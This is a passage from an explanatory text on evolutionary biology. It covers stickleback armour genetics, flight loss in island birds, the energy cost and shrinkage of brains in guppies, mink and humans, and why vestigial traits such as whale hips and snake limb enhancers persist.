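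Suppose that 3,000 marine fish settle in a lake. They carry 6,000 copies of *Eda*, of which about 60 are the low-plate variant. If one copy of the variant gives a fish 5% more offspring, each of the 60 has about a 10% chance of spreading through the lake, by the 2s rule. The chance that none of them spreads is about 0.2%. If the fish arrived without the variant, and the mutation rate were one in a million, it would take about 1,700 generations for a new mutation to arise that goes on to spread.

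### Loberg Lake

In 1982 Alaska's fish and game department poisoned Loberg Lake to improve it for anglers, killing its low-plated sticklebacks. Sea-run fish colonised the lake within six years. *Twelve Years of Contemporary Armor Evolution in a Threespine Stickleback Population* (Bell, Aguirre and Buck, 2004) gives plate counts for sticklebacks caught there every year from 1990. The last row of the table comes from Aguirre and colleagues, who continued the series.

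| Year | Fully plated | Intermediate | Low-plated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| 1991 | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| 1992 | 78% | 7% | 15% |
| 1993 | 39% | 30% | 31% |
| 1994 | 40% | 14% | 46% |
| 1995 | 37% | 13% | 50% |
| 1996 | 37% | 15% | 48% |
| 1997 | 28% | 16% | 56% |
| 1998 | 26% | 16% | 58% |
| 1999 | 20% | 14% | 66% |
| 2000 | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 2001 | 11% | 14% | 75% |
| 2017 | 1% | 3% | 96% |

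Sticklebacks in this region usually breed at two years old, so low-plated fish went from none in the sample to three-quarters of the population in five or six generations. The early figures are less reliable because the researchers sampled only one site until 1994, and the first sample had 59 fish. The sudden drop in fully plated fish between 1992 and 1993 may partly reflect where the traps were.

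Low-plated fish from a nearby stream could have produced the same trend by moving into the lake. Bell and colleagues checked this by counting gill rakers, the comb-like structures that fish use to filter food. Low-plated fish in the lake averaged 21.3 and fully plated ones 21.5, while stream fish averaged 18.1. Both kinds of lake fish therefore seem to belong to one interbreeding population of marine origin, although a few immigrants or survivors of the poisoning may have contributed the low-plate variant.

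Two later experiments make immigration an unlikely explanation. The team stocked Cheney Lake in 2009 and Scout Lake in 2011 with about 3,000 sea-run sticklebacks each, after the state had poisoned both lakes to remove invasive pike. The low-plate variant rose from less than 1% of the gene's copies at the start to 60% in Cheney Lake and 51% in Scout Lake by 2017.

### A reversal within one lifetime

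Armour could be a burden in fresh water because building bone takes calcium and other minerals, which are scarcer there than in the sea. A fish that builds fewer plates should grow faster, escape predatory insects sooner, survive the winter better and breed earlier. In 2006 biologists at the University of British Columbia tested these predictions. They caught marine sticklebacks with one copy of each *Eda* variant, put about 45 into each of four freshwater ponds and followed their offspring for a year.

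The low-plate variant started at a frequency of about 50% among the offspring. From October to the following May, the results matched the prediction. Young fish with the variant were already larger in October, and more of them survived the winter. Of the first fish to breed, 95% had at least one copy. The researchers estimated a selection coefficient of 0.52 against the full-plate variant over these months, so fish with two copies of it had about half the fitness of fish with none.

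But between July and October, selection had favoured the full-plate variant almost as strongly, with a coefficient of 0.50. The low-plate variant fell to 33% before recovering to about 51% by May. Most of the fish were still shorter than 30 millimetres, the length at which they have all their plates, so the number of plates cannot easily explain the fall. Fish with one copy of each variant also did worst in the first period and best in the second, although their armour is intermediate.

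Something other than plates must therefore affect whether these fish survive. *Adaptation via pleiotropy and linkage* (2020) notes that *Eda* also influences how sticklebacks position themselves in a school and how their lateral line, the sense organ that detects movement in water, is patterned. Two other genes lie in the same short stretch of DNA. A later analysis of the pond experiment statistically separated these effects and found selection both on the plates and on *Eda* through other traits.

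The experiment supports the idea that armour was a disadvantage late in the first year, but the effects of the two periods of selection nearly cancelled out. The variant's frequency was 57% in the first sample of the next generation and 52% a month later. A constant advantage from growing less bone would not produce this pattern, and the small net change does not fully explain the rapid rise in the Alaskan lakes.

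### The disputed benefit of fewer plates

Comparisons between lakes have not settled whether minerals or predators matter more. Smith, Spence and colleagues (2014), in *The role of calcium and predation on plate morph evolution*, studied sticklebacks on the Scottish island of North Uist. Dissolved calcium predicted how many plates the fish had, but predator abundance did not. Another team made a comparable analysis and disagreed. In 2023, *Molecular mechanisms of Eda-mediated adaptation to freshwater in threespine stickleback* still described the source of selection as unclear. *Allometric relationships in morphological traits associated with foraging* lists other proposed benefits of lighter armour, including faster bursts of swimming, easier buoyancy and lower energy use.

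*Genetics of adaptation* (2019) tested the role of predators more directly by comparing the spines, another defence, of sticklebacks in ponds with and without trout. After a generation, the absence of trout favoured shorter spines, as expected. Early in life, however, selection favoured reduced spines in both sets of ponds, and more strongly in those with trout. The trout seem to have kept young sticklebacks out of open water, where long spines are most useful. Adding a predator can therefore weaken selection for armour at one age and strengthen it at another.

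Sticklebacks that lose armour usually keep some plates. *Genomic signatures of the plateless phenotype in the threespine stickleback* (2016) reports that plateless fish occur in very few places and always alongside low-plated ones. The remaining plates probably support the spines on the fish's back, so a fish without any plates would also lose the protection of its spines.

### Armour regained in Lake Washington

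Sticklebacks have also regained plates in Lake Washington, on the edge of Seattle. In the late 1960s, most were low-plated and only 6% were fully plated. Kitano, Bolnick and colleagues (2008), in *Reverse Evolution of Armor Plates in Threespine Stickleback*, found that the fully plated share had risen to 40% by 1976 and 49% by 2005. Sticklebacks in this lake breed at one year old, so most of the change took about seven generations.

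A ship canal has connected the lake to the sea since 1917, and fully plated fish can swim in through it. Kitano and colleagues calculated that, without selection, immigrants would have had to make up about 15% of the population in every generation from 1969 to 1976 to explain the change in plating, but their genetic estimates of migration were below 0.2%. Lake fish with more marine ancestry did not have more plates than the others.

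The researchers instead propose that trout became more dangerous. The city had stopped discharging sewage into the lake in the 1960s, and the water cleared. Observers could see a white disc only 1 to 2 metres down until 1971, but 6 to 7 metres down from 1976. Cutthroat trout hunt by sight, and in a model of their foraging they could search about eight times as much water when it was clearer. Given the estimated migration, the rise in plated fish would require fully plated fish to have had 58% to 72% higher fitness than low-plated ones until 1976, and only 1% to 3% higher afterwards.

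The timing fits well, but a single lake provides no comparison. Kitano and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence that trout caused the change, and nobody measured how many sticklebacks of each kind the trout ate in the 1970s. The migration rates are long-term averages, so they could miss a short influx of marine fish, although a large one should have left some link between ancestry and plates. Selection explains the rise better than migration does, and clearer water is a plausible reason for that selection.

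Whatever the cause, the fish regained their plates as an existing gene variant became more common, so they did not have to evolve them again from scratch. The full-plate variant of *Eda* was still present in the lake, and immigrants from the sea kept adding copies.

### Smaller flight muscles on islands

Flight is also a defence, and on islands without native predatory mammals it may no longer be worth the energy it takes. The breast muscles that power the wings often make up 15% to 25% of a flying bird's weight. A bird has to grow them, carry them and supply them with energy even at rest. *Convergent morphological responses to loss of flight in rails* (2020) notes that some flightless birds use less energy at rest than related species that fly. Birds that stop flying lose this muscle when they have no other use for their wings. Penguins and many flightless ducks still have large breast muscles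 because they use their wings to swim or paddle.

In 2016 Natalie Wright, David Steadman and Christopher Witt compared 366 populations of Caribbean and Pacific island birds to see whether birds that can still fly have begun to evolve towards flightlessness. On smaller islands with fewer predatory birds and mammals, the birds tended to have smaller flight muscles and longer legs. Flightless species differ in the same direction, but by much more.

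The link with predators supports the idea that birds need less power for a rapid escape where fewer animals hunt them. But comparing living populations can't show how much the birds gain from smaller muscles. Small islands also have fewer competing species and different food, which could favour longer legs regardless of predators. Most of these populations can still fly, presumably because they need to fly to feed or move around.

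A bird might also become flightless without its wings shrinking at first. Heers, Coultley and Gregorio (2026), in *A transition toward flightlessness in Mallards*, studied mallards, Indian Runner ducks and hybrids of the two. The Runner is an upright domestic breed that can't fly for long. The results suggest that its wings are small mainly relative to its larger body. If island birds followed the same path, they may have first lost flight as a side effect of selection for size, and saved energy on muscle only later. But people bred these ducks, so wild birds did not necessarily take this route.

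### How quickly rails stopped flying

Rails, a family of mostly ground-living birds that includes coots and moorhens, have lost flight more often than any other bird family. More than a quarter of living rail species are flightless, according to *Rapid loss of flight in the Aldabra white-throated rail* (2019). The study also reports that flight has been lost in 26 bird families, but that the speed of the loss is poorly known. Many of the species that could have provided evidence are extinct, and few living groups include birds at intermediate stages.

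The flightless rail on Aldabra, an atoll in the Indian Ocean, is one of the better-dated cases. Its closest relatives on Madagascar can fly. One study estimates that the Aldabra rail took at most 80,000 to 130,000 years to lose flight, and it may have taken much less.

Fossils and geology provide a separate check. In 2019 Julian Hume and David Martill described bones of flightless rails from before and after a period when the sea covered the whole of Aldabra atoll. The flood must have killed the first population, so flying rails colonised the atoll again and lost flight a second time. Without a series of intermediate birds, the fossils can't show whether losing flight took 5,000 years or 50,000.

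The dates don't establish why rails lost flight. Even 5,000 years is thousands of rail generations, long enough for weak selection to have a large effect. Selection is a likely cause because unrelated island birds have repeatedly lost flight. Some flightless birds also use less energy, which could explain why selection favoured the loss.

### When people brought predators

People reached most remote islands within the last few thousand years, often with rats, dogs, pigs or cats. Flightless birds, many of which nested on the ground, were vulnerable to these animals and to human hunters. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* (2023) estimates that people have driven about 1,300 to 1,500 bird species extinct since the Late Pleistocene, roughly one in nine, with 61% of the losses in the Pacific. The estimate depends on a model, because more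 than half of these species have left no known remains. Similarly, *Shared traits underlie prehistoric bird extinctions on continents and islands* reports that about 75% of known bird extinctions before the year 1500 were on islands.

Flightless species are over-represented among extinct birds (reviewed in *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity in the Anthropocene*, 2026). Flightlessness may not be the only reason, since many of these birds were also large, which made them attractive to hunters, or lived on a single island and had small populations.

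The extinctions also hide how often birds have lost flight. In 2020 Ferran Sayol and colleagues added 581 species that people had wiped out to the list of living birds. This increased the number of species by 5% but quadrupled the number of flightless ones. They estimated that birds have lost flight independently at least 150 times, about four times the estimate from living species alone. The true number could be higher, because many flightless species may have left no remains.

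On Guam, biologists saw such a decline as it happened. The brown tree snake reached the island around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and by the late 1980s the flightless Guam rail had disappeared from the wild. It survived only because biologists had taken some of the last birds into captivity. On Aldabra, cats eliminated the atoll's own flightless rail from several islands. Conservationists reintroduced it to one of them in 1999, after the cats had gone, and with nothing there to hunt it, the flightless bird multiplied.

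### Genetic steps of different sizes

Sticklebacks in Lake Washington and rails on Guam both faced more dangerous predators within a few decades. The sticklebacks still had a variant of the gene *Eda* that restored most of their armour in one step. *Eda* accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in plate number, both in lakes and in laboratory crosses. No comparable variant is known in flightless rails, which would need larger muscles, longer wings and a deeper breastbone together to regain flight.

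The fish in Loberg Lake show how much the size of a gene's effect matters, even within one trait. While the *Eda* variant was replacing fully plated fish with low-plated ones, genes with smaller effects were changing the number of plates among the low-plated fish. Their average fell only from 6.8 to 6.4 plates per side between 1992 and 2001, about a quarter of the way to the 5.1 of the lake's original population. Since then it has varied without a clear trend.

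Many genes can still change quickly if the variants are already present. Aguirre and colleagues describe 344 regions of the genome where freshwater sticklebacks differ from marine ones. In the young Alaskan lakes, the freshwater variants in about 40% of these regions rose from a frequency of around 1% to at least 50% within ten generations. Simulations suggest that neighbouring variants rose together, so each one, including the *Eda* variant, probably gave less of an advantage than its rapid rise implies.

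The genetics of flight loss is much less certain. In 2017 Alejandro Burga and colleagues compared the flightless Galápagos cormorant with three relatives that fly. They found potentially damaging changes in several genes that affect cilia, hair-like structures through which cells receive growth signals. This suggests that many genes contributed, but some of the changes may have come after the cormorant stopped flying, since it separated from its relatives about two million years ago. Flightless birds resemble overgrown chicks, and breast muscles and wings develop late, so a few changes in the timing of growth might have had large effects.

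Island birds probably started with fewer existing variants than the sticklebacks did. If ten rails reach an atoll, they carry 20 copies of each gene, and the chance that at least one copy is a variant with a frequency of 1% is only about 18%. Among 3,000 sticklebacks, such a variant is almost certain to be present. A small group of birds would more often have to wait for new mutations.

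## The cost of brains and cases where brains shrank

Brain tissue, like flight muscle, uses energy even when an animal is at rest. Nerve cells constantly pump charged atoms across their membranes to stay ready to fire, and they also make the chemicals that carry signals between them. An adult human's brain is about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, according to *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates*. Most other vertebrates spend a smaller share. In 1981 Jonathan Mink and colleagues found that the brain and spinal cord use 2% to 8% of the energy the body spends at rest in most of the species they compared.

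If an animal's brain uses 5% of its resting energy, a brain one fifth smaller saves about 1%, provided that energy use falls in proportion to size. Selection should favour the smaller brain if that saving helps the animal more than having a smaller brain harms it.

### The expensive-tissue hypothesis

The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet the two species use similar amounts of energy at rest per kilogram of body weight. In their expensive-tissue hypothesis of 1995, Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that human ancestors made up for the larger brain by evolving a smaller gut, another organ that uses a lot of energy. They calculated that the human gut is about 60% of the size expected in a primate of our weight, and that the energy this saves roughly matches the extra energy the brain uses. A small gut needs food that is easy to digest, so they linked the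 change to a richer diet.

If the trade-off applied to mammals in general, species with large brains should have small guts. Ana Navarrete and colleagues tested this in 2011 with 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. According to *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress*, they found no such relationship between the brain and the gut, or any other organ that uses a lot of energy, after allowing for fat-free body mass. Species with larger brains did tend to carry less fat. The result is evidence against a general rule, but it doesn't rule out a trade-off with the gut in one lineage, such as ours.

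Other comparisons are mixed too. Bats with larger brains tend to have smaller testes, but this doesn't hold for mammals generally, according to *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions*. The same study found that two groups of rodents had smaller brains at high altitude than at low altitude, which would make sense if thin air limits how much brain an animal can supply with oxygen.

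### Guppies bred for brain size

Species differ in many ways besides their brains, so comparing them can't easily isolate the cost of a large brain. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) instead used selective breeding to change brain size within a single species.

Researchers started with three separate stocks of 75 breeding pairs of guppies. They had to kill a fish to weigh its brain, so they let each pair produce at least two broods first. They then calculated how far each parent's brain was above or below the weight expected for its body length, and added the two values for each pair. Offspring of the top quarter of pairs founded a large-brained line, and offspring of the bottom quarter founded a small-brained one. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes how they repeated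 this selection in later generations, ending up with three lines of each kind.

After two generations, relative brain size differed by 9% between the large-brained and small-brained lines. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* infers from this speed that the necessary gene variants were already present. By the fifth generation the difference was 15.4%, and the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons (*Brain size does not predict learning strategies*).

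Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones in a learning task. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues later found that large-brained males learned a maze faster (*A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search*, 2014). But the large-brained lines also had smaller guts and fewer offspring (Bushwick, *Bigger Brains Come at a Cost*). Large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. They fed as readily as small-brained females and digested their food no more efficiently, so better digestion did not make up for the smaller gut (*The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*).

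The psychologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the first learning test showed that larger brains improve learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation of the test in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. In a later experiment, 96 females did a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and brain size did not predict which learning strategy they used. The advantage of a larger brain therefore seems to depend on the task.

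The effect of brain size on survival also depends on sex. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports an effect only in females.

The experiment had no unselected lines for comparison, so it is unclear whether enlarging the brain reduced the gut or shrinking the brain allowed the gut to grow. Either would be a trade-off. Aiello welcomed experiments of this kind, but she told National Geographic that she was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies and wanted to see the same work done in mammals such as mice (*Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*).

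### Islands, bats and winter shrews

The best-known case of a shrunken brain is *Myotragus*, an extinct goat-like animal from the Balearic Islands. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* cites an estimate that its brain was 50% smaller than those of similar animals of the same weight. The proposed causes are a lack of predators and competition for scarce food.

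The estimated reduction depends on which relatives *Myotragus* is compared with. *Virtual endocast of the Late Miocene Hoplitomeryx matthei (Artiodactyla, Hoplitomerycidae)* (Orgebin, van der Geer and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison with mainland relatives from the Late Miocene, which ended about 5 million years ago. The *Myotragus* brain was only about 17% smaller than theirs, and the species may have inherited much of its small brain from its mainland ancestor. If mainland brains grew later, comparing *Myotragus* with living relatives would overstate how much its brain shrank on the island.

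Orgebin and colleagues examined another island animal, the five-horned *Hoplitomeryx*, which weighed about 29 kilograms and had a brain of about 73 grams. That is 0.68 times the brain mass expected for its weight, compared with 0.44 for *Myotragus*. But the argali, a living wild sheep from the Asian mainland, has a ratio of 0.63, so a low ratio alone doesn't indicate that an animal lived on an island. Some other island mammals have brains as large as those of their mainland relatives, or larger.

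Bats provide an example that doesn't involve islands. In 2005 Kamran Safi, Marc Seid and Dina Dechmann estimated the brain size of ancestral bats from living species. They concluded that brains had shrunk in fast-flying bats and grown in those that manoeuvre through cluttered habitats. A heavy brain may be a particular burden in fast flight. However, the ancestral brain size is an estimate, and the link between brain size and flight style is a correlation.

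The common shrew's brain shrinks within a single lifetime. After a young shrew reaches full size in summer, its brain loses 21% of its mass on average before winter, then partly regrows in spring (*Fifty years of data show the effects of climate*). *Seasonal and comparative evidence of adaptive gene expression* gives maximum losses of 26% for the brain and 18% for the whole body, so the brain shrinks by only about 10% relative to the body. Biologists think the shrinkage helps shrews survive winter, when food is scarce, because a smaller body and brain need less energy.

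Scarce food may not fully explain this cycle. European moles also shrink their skulls in winter. Iberian moles have the least food in summer, so researchers expected them to shrink then, but their skulls don't change size. *Winter conditions, not resource availability alone, may drive reversible seasonal skull size* therefore attributes the cycle to winter climate. Whatever its cause, the cycle is a flexible response and not an evolutionary loss, because a shrew's genes don't change between summer and spring.

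### Domesticated animals and feral mink

Domesticated mammals usually have smaller brains for their body size than their wild ancestors, with the largest reductions in the regions that handle sight, sound and smell. People feed and protect these animals, which may relax selection for large brains. But people also breed many of them for size or meat, and relative brain size falls when the body grows more than the brain, even if the brain doesn't shrink. Selection for tameness may also shrink the brain as a side effect.

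Captivity can also reduce brain size within one generation. *The endangered brain* reports that captive guppies and steelhead trout have smaller brains than wild ones, although small marsupials called dunnarts showed no reduction after two to seven generations in captivity.

If the reduction is an adaptation to captivity, brains might grow again in animals that return to the wild. *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral* (Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues, 2023) compares 292 skulls from wild, farmed and feral American mink, a species bred for fur since the 1920s. The wild mink came from North America, and the farmed and feral mink came from Poland, where escaped mink had established themselves by the late 1970s. The researchers filled each braincase with small steel beads to measure its volume, then divided the volume by the cube of skull length.

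The table shows the results for males, with wild mink set at 100. The last column uses the study's medians, so it differs slightly from values calculated from the first two columns.

| Males | Skull length | Braincase volume | Volume relative to skull length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Farmed | 115 | 114 | 77 |
| Feral | 107 | 114 | 93 |

Relative brain volume was 29% lower in farmed females than in wild ones, and 8% lower in feral females than in wild ones. So relative brain size nearly recovered in less than 50 years, or a little over 40 generations.

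The mink's braincase stayed about the same size on the farms and in the wild. Farmers bred larger mink, which made the braincase smaller relative to the body, and its relative size rose again as feral mink became smaller. Selection may have kept the brain from shrinking along with the body, but the skulls can't show whether it did. The Polish mink may also descend from different wild populations than those the North American skulls represent.

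Most feral animals that researchers have measured kept their small brains. *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* lists feral mink, Australian dingoes and Sardinian pigs as exceptions. The pigs regained larger brains and more densely packed neurons in the parts that process smell, but they still lack some of the proteins that wild boars use to smell.

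Pohle and colleagues suggest that mink differ because their close relatives, the weasels, shrink and regrow their brains each year as shrews do, so the whole group may have unusually flexible brains. Domestication also left all of the mink's brain regions in place, whereas it severely reduced entire regions in other species. *Getting Back to Nature* proposes another explanation, that many feral populations lack the necessary genetic variation or have not had enough time. Dingoes, which have lived wild for at least 3,000 years, fit the second explanation. Mink had spent only decades on farms when they escaped, so they had probably lost less variation than pigs or dogs.

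### The dispute over human brains

Anthropologists have reported since the 1930s that human brains are smaller now than during the last Ice Age, which ended about 11,700 years ago. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues tried to date the change in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021). They collected the volumes of 985 skulls of humans, their extinct relatives and fossil apes from the past 10 million years, and fitted a line whose slope could change at several points. The line turned sharply downward at the last of these points, about 3,000 years ago.

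They argued that the shrinkage was too recent to have resulted from farming, smaller bodies or selection against aggression. They suggested instead that large brains became less necessary because people in complex societies could rely on knowledge held by others, and they compared this with brain evolution in ants.

Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that the data could not support such a date. More than half of the skulls dated from the most recent 100 years, while only 23, from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, dated from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. Complex societies also arose at different times in different regions, so a single worldwide date would be odd. When Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the skulls within each century, so that the large modern sample counted as one point, the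 change disappeared. They concluded that human brain size had been stable for 300,000 years.

DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023) replied in *Human brains have shrunk* that this averaging gives a single unusual skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. In their revised data, 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from before the end of the Ice Age averaged 1,458 cubic centimetres. Their modern sample averaged 1,304, and an independent survey of 5,288 modern skulls averaged 1,349. They also listed 19 earlier studies that found a decrease, which averaged 8.5%.

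The reply gives good evidence that the Ice Age skulls in these collections are larger than modern ones. Its evidence for dating the change to 3,000 years ago is much weaker, because comparing Ice Age skulls with modern ones can't show when the change happened. The skulls are also an uneven sample of past populations, with Europe heavily represented. Bodies have become smaller too, although the anthropologist John Hawks calculated that this would account for only about 22 cubic centimetres of the decrease in brain size.

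The speed of the proposed decrease in brain size is only a weak reason to doubt it. A decrease of about one standard deviation in 3,000 years, or some 120 generations, is less than 1% of a standard deviation per generation, which weak selection could produce. Poorer childhood nutrition might also produce it without any genetic change. Some decrease since the Ice Age seems likely, but its timing and cause are still uncertain.

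### Brain size and ability

Even a confirmed decrease in brain volume would not show that people became less capable. DeSilva and colleagues' conversion gives Albert Einstein a skull volume of about 1,291 cubic centimetres, slightly below the modern average. Volume also doesn't measure how many neurons a brain has or how they connect.

Brain size has some relationship with ability across species. Pohle and colleagues cite a study of 39 carnivore species in which those with larger brains were better at solving a technical problem. But they also cite experiments in which domesticated rats and dogs did better than their wild counterparts at some learning or social tasks, despite having smaller brains.

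Researchers in these studies weighed brains, measured skulls and tested how well animals learned, but they did not measure consciousness. Any of the things they measured could change without a change in what the animal experiences, so the studies don't show that any animal stopped being conscious when its brain shrank.

The archaeological record gives little support for a simple link between brain volume and achievement in humans. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* points out that technology and culture advanced during the last 10,000 years, when brains supposedly shrank by about 10%. People can build on what earlier generations learned, so this progress doesn't show whether individuals became more or less capable.

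## Why some costly or useless traits persist

Animals keep a large brain where it helps them more than its energy use harms them. Parts that seem to do nothing are harder to explain. Whales have no hind legs, for example, yet nearly all have a pair of small hip bones that no longer connect to the spine. Such a part may have a use that biologists have overlooked, or losing it may damage something else.

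### Whale hips and covered eyes

The ancestors of whales and dolphins lived on land and returned to the water about 54 million years ago. Their hips then shrank over roughly seven million years. Yet 90 of the 92 living species still have hip bones, which a 1989 biology textbook called "useless vestiges". In the other two, the pygmy and dwarf sperm whales, sheets of cartilage seem to have replaced the bones.

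In male whales and dolphins, the pelvic bones anchor the muscles that move the penis. Dines, Otárola-Castillo and colleagues (2014), in *Sexual selection targets cetacean pelvic bones*, reasoned that if selection maintains the bones for this purpose, they should be larger in species whose males compete more intensely to fertilise females. They estimated this competition from testes weight relative to body length, because males tend to have larger testes in species whose females mate with several partners. They laser-scanned bones from 130 animals of 29 species.

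Species with relatively large testes also had relatively large male hip bones (a correlation of 0.55). The first pair of ribs, which play no part in mating, showed no such pattern (0.01). The hip bones had also diverged more in shape between related species that differed more in relative testes size.

The comparison with ribs makes it unlikely that species with large testes simply have large bones. In one version of the analysis, limited to animals with both hip bones and ribs, the link narrowly missed statistical significance. But anatomy also supports the link, since male rats cannot mate after surgeons detach the corresponding muscles. Female whales show the same pattern in their hip bones, which anchor muscles attached to the clitoris. Those bones may have their own use, or females may have them only because both sexes develop in a similar way. Mating does not explain the remnants of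 thigh or shin bones that some whales also have inside the body, since these do not attach to the genital muscles.

The blind mole-rat, a burrowing rodent of the Middle East, has eyes less than a millimetre across, covered by furred skin, and cannot see images. Kashash, Smarsh and colleagues (2022), in *Alone, in the dark*, explain that its eyes still detect the little light that reaches them, which sets the animal's daily rhythm and helps it adjust to the seasons. When researchers removed mole-rats' eyes, the animals no longer responded to light.

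The retina seems to have become specialised for this task. Esquiva, Avivi and Hannibal (2016), in *Non-image Forming Light Detection by Melanopsin, Rhodopsin, and Long-Middlewave (L/W) Cone Opsin*, counted about 890 ganglion cells, which send signals from the retina to the brain, in each eye. A rat has more than 50,000. About 750 of the mole-rat's cells contained melanopsin, a light-sensitive pigment that helps set the body clock. In mice, only a few per cent of ganglion cells contain it. The mole-rat's nerve connections to the brain's clock are similar to those of sighted animals, but those to the regions that process images have greatly shrunk.

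DNA comparisons also suggest that selection has maintained only part of the eye. Roscito, Sameith and colleagues (2018), in *Phenotype loss is associated with widespread divergence of the gene regulatory landscape*, compared four burrowing mammals with degenerate eyes, including the blind mole-rat, to other mammals. In the burrowers, DNA that controls lens genes had changed more than DNA that controls retinal genes. That makes sense if these animals no longer need to focus light but still need to detect it.

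### Leg DNA in snakes

Snakes lost their legs more than 100 million years ago but have kept much of the DNA that controls leg growth in other animals. This DNA consists of *enhancers*, stretches that switch a gene on in particular parts of the embryo. In *Shared Enhancer Activity in the Limbs and Phallus*, Infante, Mihala and colleagues (2015) proposed that some of these enhancers survive because they also act in the genitals. Limbs and genitals both grow from small buds and use many of the same genes.

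*Snake Genomes Reveal Shared Plans for Making Legs, Penises* (Yong, 2015) reports that researchers found counterparts of 65 mammalian limb enhancers in the genomes of a boa constrictor, a Burmese python and a king cobra. About half of these were also active in the genitals of mice. A mutation that destroyed one of those shared enhancers could damage a snake's genitals, even though the snake has no legs to harm. Enhancers are stretches of DNA that are not themselves genes, but like genes they can be pleiotropic.

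Infante and colleagues deleted one enhancer, called HLEB, from mice, which then developed smaller hips and a smaller penis bone. When inserted into mice, a lizard's version of HLEB was active in both the limbs and the genitals, but the python and cobra versions had lost their activity in the limbs. In the University of Georgia's *Blueprints for limbs encoded in the snake genome*, Douglas Menke, who led the work, suggests calling these stretches of DNA "appendage enhancers".

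Roscito and colleagues examined a much larger set of 5,786 conserved stretches of DNA that overlap limb enhancers. Only about 5% had clearly decayed in snakes, and 36% showed no sign of decay. The enhancers conserved in snakes were twice as likely as the decayed ones to be active in the genitals too, which supports the idea that pleiotropy is a major reason they survived.

An important limb enhancer called ZRS did decay in snakes. It controls *sonic hedgehog*, a gene that also affects eye development in cavefish. *Progressive Loss of Function in a Limb Enhancer during Snake Evolution* (Kvon, Kamneva and colleagues, 2016) found that ZRS lost its function gradually. It has changed less in pythons and boas, which still have tiny remnants of hind legs, than in snakes with no trace of them. Mice with a snake's version in place of their own grew severely shortened legs. *Caecilian Genomes Reveal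 the Molecular Basis of Adaptation* (2023) found no recognisable ZRS in three caecilians, which are legless amphibians. Legless lizards still have an intact ZRS, perhaps because they lost their legs more recently.

An enhancer's survival does not prove that snakes use it in their genitals. *Reorganisation of Hoxd regulatory landscapes during the evolution of a snake-like body* (2016) examined two stretches of DNA that contact the gene *Hoxd13* in the developing genitals of mice. Snakes have well-preserved versions of both, but contact with the gene did not increase significantly in their genitals. In the paper's published peer review, a reviewer also warned that a snake enhancer may behave differently in a mouse, because the two animals' gene-control systems have evolved separately.

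### Seven neck vertebrae

Sometimes a trait persists because changing it disrupts an embryo's development. Almost every mammal has seven neck vertebrae, while the number varies widely in birds and reptiles. Even a giraffe has only seven, each of them long. Whales also have seven, thin and often partly fused, although their short necks would seem to need fewer.

The position of the boundary between neck and chest depends on *Hox* genes, which are active early in development, while many other organs are forming. In 2006 Frietson Galis and colleagues examined X-rays of human fetuses and infants who had died. Many had a rib on the seventh neck vertebra, a change that partly turns it into a chest vertebra. Only about 1% of adults have such a rib. The researchers concluded that most individuals with this change die before they can reproduce, probably because of serious defects that tend to accompany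 the rib rather than the rib itself.

Fetuses that died are not a random sample, and many kinds of defect are common among them. The X-rays therefore can't show that the same disruption caused both the rib and the other defects. Sloths and manatees provide some further evidence. They are the only living mammals that don't usually have seven neck vertebrae, and in 2011 Galis's group found that their skeletons often have other abnormalities associated with such changes. The group suggested that they survive these defects because they are less active and have a slow metabolism. A similar constraint may explain why cavefish embryos still start to grow eyes.

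### Unused DNA in small populations

Less than 2% of human DNA encodes proteins, and about half consists of mobile DNA and its remains. Much of the rest has no known use either. Selection may have failed to remove this DNA because each piece uses so little energy.

The table uses the earlier energy estimates for unused DNA. The shortest useless stretch that selection could remove is the drift limit (1/Ne in bacteria, 1/(2Ne) in animals) divided by the fitness cost per letter.

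| Organism | Ne | Drift limit | Fitness cost of 1,000 unused letters | Shortest stretch selection could remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 2 in a million | about 5 letters |
| Invertebrate | 1 million | 1 in 2 million | 7 in a billion | about 70,000 letters |
| Vertebrate | 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 7 in a billion | about 7 million letters |

Most pieces of mobile DNA are shorter than 10,000 letters. In a vertebrate, selection can remove a piece that damages a gene, but not one that only adds to the length of the genome. Together, though, three billion unused letters would reduce fitness by about 2%, based on the figure in the table. But a typical deletion removes only a tiny part of the genome, so it improves fitness too little for selection to favour it.

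Plants with small effective populations should accumulate DNA in the same way. But in 2010 Kenneth Whitney and Theodore Garland reanalysed data on a range of species and found that the link between effective population size and genome size disappeared once they allowed for how closely the species were related. A small effective population may allow a genome to grow, but how large it becomes also depends on how often mobile DNA copies itself and how often deletions occur.

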